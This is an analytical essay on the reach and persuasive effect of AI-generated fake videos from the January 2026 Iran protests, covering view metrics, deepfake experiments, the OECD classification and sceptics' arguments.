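Instagram made views its main metric in August 2024. It counts a view each time one of its short videos, called Reels, starts to play or replay, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Makes ‘Views’ The Primary Metric for Photos* (2024). A Reel that loops four times on one phone can add four views. Meta's *Instagram Media Insights* describes two metrics that would be more useful here. Reach is an estimate of how many different accounts have seen a Reel, and the skip rate is the percentage of first plays that people abandon within three seconds. Only account owners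 can look these up, so Elnaz Mansouri could probably find out how many accounts the 60 million views of her phone-light video came from, while DW could report only the views.

Suppose that of 1,000 people who come across a clip, 600 scroll past it within two seconds, 300 watch it once and 100 watch it three times. By Instagram's rule, the clip gets 1,200 views. An X post with the clip would get 1,000 views if it appeared once on each person's screen. Only 400 people watched for more than two seconds. Emplifi reports that X counts a view of a video advertisement only when at least half the video is in view for two seconds, which would give a figure closer to 400.

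Adding up views from several platforms also counts some people repeatedly. Someone who followed the protests closely may have seen the Basij clip on X, the street sign on TikTok and the rallies somewhere else. The 3.5 million views could have come from about 3.5 million people who each watched one video once, or from about 250,000 who each watched all seven twice, and the published figures don't show which is closer to the truth. The figures also leave out anyone who received a clip in a private message, and views of any public copies that NewsGuard didn't find.

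### The total in proportion

The typical video may have had far fewer views than the average of 500,000. The most-viewed known post accounts for about 21% of the total. Without it, about 2.78 million views remain, an average of at most about 463,000 for each of the other six videos. If one of those six had two million views, the other five would average about 156,000.

Mansouri's original post had about 17 times as many views as all seven videos together. The ratio of viewers is probably different, because Instagram counts replays. Even if the average viewer played her video three times, it would have had about 20 million viewers, nearly six times NewsGuard's total view count. One Instagram post of the recycled cigarette clip from Canada also had more views than the Basij post.

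The most useful comparison would be with genuine footage, but AFP and DW give no view counts for any genuine protest video, or for the recycled clips from Greece and Nepal. Chopra writes that AI visuals have "flooded the web" and often overshadow authentic images during major news events, but nobody has published the numbers needed to check this for Iran. The seven fakes had a tenth as many views as genuine protest clips if people watched the genuine clips 35 million times that week, and a thousandth as many if they watched them 3.5 billion times.

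### From seeing a clip to acting on it

Before a fake video can do harm by deceiving people, someone has to see it, take it for real, and change a belief because of it, and perhaps also act on the new belief. View counts are evidence only that people saw the video, and weak evidence even of that, because a post can appear on a screen without anyone looking at it.

No one has published a survey of people who saw the seven videos. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, reviewers failed to recognise about 40% of the AI-generated crisis clips, and applying that rate to 3.5 million views would give about 1.4 million mistaken viewings. But those reviewers knew they were meant to spot AI. Xue and colleagues also asked people to judge each clip, and their participants had almost no overall leaning towards calling videos real or AI-generated. People scrolling through a feed may never consider whether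 a clip is AI-generated, which would make them easier to fool. They can also read replies pointing out that a clip is fake, though, which participants in these experiments could not.

Visible errors may have made some viewers doubt the videos. Three studies in *Is Seeing Believing?* (Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues, 2026) found that distortions and deepfake artefacts can make a video less credible. The flying glass in the Basij clip could have made it less credible to anyone who noticed the glass.

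Viewers' politics may influence whether they believe a clip more than signs of AI do. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a March 2024 post in which the Israeli news presenter Jonny Gould shared what he alleged was a recording of Sudan's army chief, General al-Burhan, talking to a deputy. Investigators found that the recording was AI-generated, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most of the distrust came from people whose political views clashed with Gould's story, and some commenters believed the recording but rejected his interpretation of it. Commenters are usually a small and opinionated part of an audience, so this doesn't show what everyone else thought. Researchers could study the replies to the January clips in the same way, but no one appears to have done so.

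Believing that a clip is real doesn't necessarily change a viewer's opinions. Earlier research cited in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* found that people are less likely to spot a deepfake when they agree with its content, so the people most easily fooled by a clip are often those whose opinions it would change least.

Suppose, for example, that a million people see a clip and half of them already agree with its message. It fools 60% of those who agree and 20% of those who don't, which is 300,000 and 100,000 people. Only the second group has an opinion that the clip could reverse. Someone who knew only the overall rate of 40% and applied it to the 500,000 who disagree would get 200,000, twice the correct figure. The 300,000 fooled viewers who already agreed might become more certain of their views, which could also do harm but is harder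 to measure.

The last step is action, and sharing is the easiest action to observe. Xue and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to send each clip to family or friends, and the answers averaged 2.4 on a seven-point scale, so most people were reluctant. But those clips showed everyday scenes, and people with strong feelings about Iran may have been much more willing to share a protest video. AFP and The National give no repost counts for the seven videos.

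There is also no published evidence that the clips led anyone to donate, vote differently or join a protest. The most dangerous effect would be to draw people in Iran onto streets where security forces were shooting, but these videos are unlikely to have done so because few people in Iran could see them that week.

### Experiments on AI video and belief

Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 show that a fake video can change viewers' opinions of the person in it, at least for a short time. The three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* used videos of invented people confessing to something. *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes about fabricated political scandals. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study led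 by Michael Hameleers of the University of Amsterdam, which followed people for a week after they saw a manipulated speech by a real politician.

In the table, guilt ratings run from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). The effect size d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within the groups. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

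| Experiment | Participants | What they saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The continued influence*, first experiment | 175 in the US | A face-swapped official admitting to a bribe, after a warning that the video was fake | Average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 for people who couldn't hear the confession (d = 0.96) |
| Second experiment | 275 in the US | The same fake with no warning, a general warning about deepfakes, or a specific one | 2.14, 0.73 and 0.62 respectively, against −0.29 without an audible confession |
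| Third experiment | 223 in the UK | An AI-generated vegan influencer admitting that she ate meat, after a specific warning | 1.04, against 2.00 for a real video without a warning (d = 0.53) |
| *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* | 443 | Fabricated scandals as deepfake video, synthetic audio or text | False memories, and in some cases a fall of up to 20% in voting intention |
| Hameleers' study, in Petrova | More than 3,000 in the US and the Netherlands | Manipulated speeches by Nancy Pelosi or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma | Lower opinions of both politicians, which had mostly recovered by the end of the week |

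The confession experiments produced large effects, but under conditions that made large effects more likely. Participants had never heard of the official or the influencer and had little information besides the video. They may also have treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge, which the researchers could not rule out. People who saw the Basij clip in January could draw on years of news about Iran, and many had firm opinions.

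The same experiments are relevant to the two January clips whose makers or posters disclosed the use of AI. Among participants who accepted that the video was fake, 28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third still relied on its content to conclude that the official was guilty. A viewer who read Mansouri's caption, or noticed the small notice on the "Trump St" clip, might likewise have come away with a stronger impression of the protests. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* reports a similar result. In that study, a warning accounted for about 18% of the variation in how fake the video seemed, but only about 6% of the variation in how reliable people found it.

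Hameleers' study is a better guide to the January videos in one respect, because it measured beliefs about a political movement as well as about a person. In the fake video, Pelosi sympathised with the people who stormed the US Capitol in 2021. Viewers thought less of her but did not view the riot more favourably. A fake video of a rally might likewise do little to change what people think of the Islamic Republic. The analogy is loose, since most Americans had already made up their minds about the Capitol riot, and many foreigners know much less about Iran. The researchers also ran the study in 2021 with voice actors and visibly imperfect video, and participants found the fakes much less believable than genuine speeches.

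American participants in the study who saw the fake Pelosi video twice lowered their opinion of her further, although they did not find her words any more believable. This complicates the usual advice to discount repeat views. A clip with 500,000 views may have been seen once by 500,000 people or twice by 250,000, and it isn't obvious which would give it more influence.

*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* found that its deepfakes were not consistently more effective than plain text, which raises doubts about how much the video itself adds. The written claim on the "Trump St" clip, that Iranians were renaming the streets after Trump, might have misled many people without the video.

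None of these experiments used crowd scenes, where the likely error is misjudging how many people support a cause. Researchers could test for this fairly simply by showing one group the fake rally and another an unrelated clip, asking both what share of Iranians support the government, and repeating the question a week later.

### The OECD monitor's classification

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI into incidents, in which AI has caused harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Spread Misinformation During Iran Protests* lists the January videos as an incident.

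The stated reason is that the use of AI "directly led to harm in the form of misinformation and distortion of facts". The explanation is inconsistent about the effects on people. At first, such falsehoods "can" harm communities by undermining trust, spreading false narratives and potentially escalating tensions, but the last sentence treats harm to communities, through misinformation and social disruption, as having already happened. The explanation includes no example of anyone who lost trust or of any dispute that got worse.

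The monitor marks this explanation as AI-generated, and a notice on the page warns against reporting its information as the official view of the OECD or its members. The entry is therefore not an OECD finding that the videos caused harm.

Software may have written the explanation, but the classification could still be right. That depends on whether spreading a falsehood is a harm in itself. If it is, evidence that people saw the videos is nearly enough to call them an incident, and almost any popular fake about a serious event is one too. If harm means an effect on what people believe or do, the evidence supports calling the videos a hazard.

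### Are fears about AI misinformation overblown?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown. Misinformation was already easy to make before generative AI, and most of it went unnoticed. Because people have limited attention, a larger supply should increase consumption only if it meets a demand that existing falsehoods don't. Most people see very little misinformation. Those who see a lot seek it out, and they tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions.

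They make a similar argument about quality. Because people mostly consume reliable sources, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. A simple calculation gives about the same range. Let m be the share of attention that goes to misleading content, and suppose AI makes that content k times as attractive while reliable content stays the same:

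new share = k × m ÷ (k × m + 1 − m)

Suppose m is the share of items that are misleading, and k is how many times as much attention the average misleading item gets as the average other item. Misleading content then gets half of all attention when k = (1 − m) ÷ m. If m is 5%, k has to be 19, and if m is 1%, k has to be 99.

This calculation is less reassuring during a blackout. If misleading clips had made up a fifth of what people abroad watched about the protests, k would need to be only 4. Nobody has measured that share for January, but the blackout reduced the supply of reliable footage when interest was highest, leaving demand for pictures from Iran unmet. Simon, Altay and Mercier limit their argument mainly to wealthy democracies with competitive media. Many viewers of the January clips probably lived in such countries, but their news media could not report freely from Iran.

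Sceptics can still reasonably reply that old footage could meet the same demand at no cost. BBC Verify's Shayan Sardarizadeh found that it was a bigger problem than AI video in January. Without AI video generators, people abroad might have watched more old clips from Greece and Nepal.

A later review of the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay's *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen. Elections are a limited guide to what happened in January, because voters usually have months to learn about candidates and plenty of other coverage. Video generators have also improved considerably since 2024. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) consider more recent technology and reach a similar conclusion. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news and lasting changes in public opinion to remain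 difficult to achieve.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for groups with few resources, because AI lets them produce material they could not have made before. This describes what happened in January well, since users abroad needed no footage or contacts in Iran. Nyhan and colleagues also make an exception for state control over AI development, which could let a government build its preferred account of events into the software. Nothing published about the seven videos suggests this happened.

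Researchers on the other side worry more about volume, realism and trust. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) write that AI-generated video and audio may worsen misinformation, partly because people may acquire false information from it. Timothy Graham, the digital media expert who spoke to BBC Verify about the 2026 war, called the scale "deeply concerning", according to UNB's *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online*. His concern about how much false material circulates is compatible with the sceptics' view that any one clip persuades few people.

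The sceptics have the better evidence on persuasion. The seven videos had a modest audience, and the experiments found little sign of lasting changes in political belief. The phone-light video is harder for them to explain because that one AI-generated clip reached an enormous audience, though its maker had disclosed the use of AI. Their case is weaker on trust. Simon, Altay and Mercier correctly point out that people could dismiss true evidence as fake long before generative AI, but AI-enhanced pictures of real events in Iran gave viewers new reasons to doubt what had happened. A study of whether fakes persuade people would not detect that damage.

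### NewsGuard's tally for the 2026 war

AI-generated clips about Iran drew large audiences about six months before the protests. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* describes videos from June 2025 of a woman reporting from a burning prison in Tehran and of high-rises reduced to rubble in Tel Aviv. Some had millions of views on X and TikTok. EDMO's *The first AI war* also mentions fake footage of protests that never happened.

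The AI-generated protest videos might still have been an early sign of what came during the war that began on 28 February. Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues (2026) report in *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* that by 13 November NewsGuard had identified 169 false claims about the war, with hundreds of millions of views in total. They report that the claims overwhelmingly favoured Iran, although only a handful came from Iranian state media. They also found a shift from misused photographs and videos to AI-generated imagery, and a growing number of false accusations that authentic media was AI-generated.

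The tally grew fastest in the first months. An earlier version by Marchl and colleagues listed 151 claims on 28 August, an average of nearly six new claims a week since the war began. Over the next 11 weeks, NewsGuard added 18, fewer than two a week. The slowdown may reflect less fighting, less public interest or less time spent looking.

NewsGuard's count for the war is 24 times its count for the protests, but the two counts measure different things. The January list contains only AI-generated videos, while the wartime list contains false claims of any kind, and several videos can support one claim. The wartime list includes old footage passed off as an attack on the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln, a real missile photograph with writing added by an AI tool, and the false claim that a genuine video of Netanyahu was AI-generated. NewsGuard has not published how many of the 169 wartime claims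 involved AI-generated video.

The view totals are also hard to compare. "Hundreds of millions" means at least 200 million, or about 1.2 million views per wartime claim, compared with an average of 500,000 per January video. But each claim may have spread through many posts over several months, so these averages don't show that wartime fakes were more than twice as popular. The January announcement came 17 days after the protests began, while the wartime tally covers more than eight months of a conflict that also involved the United States and Israel.

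BBC Verify's count is a somewhat better comparison because it covered only AI-generated videos and fabricated satellite images of the war, which still had hundreds of millions of views. AI fakes about the war very probably had a much larger audience than the seven videos NewsGuard counted. Some of that increase must come from greater interest in a war, so it doesn't measure how much more common AI fakes had become.

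The shift that Marchl and colleagues describe is more informative than the totals. In NewsGuard's account of the war, misused footage came first, and AI-generated imagery became more prominent later. Old footage was also the main problem for BBC Verify in January, so January may have resembled the early part of the war. But in Sardarizadeh's experience, AI had already overtaken older methods in June 2025, so the change was not steady from one crisis to the next. NewsGuard could make the comparison much firmer by publishing the number of AI-generated videos it found in the first 17 days of the war, with the views of each.
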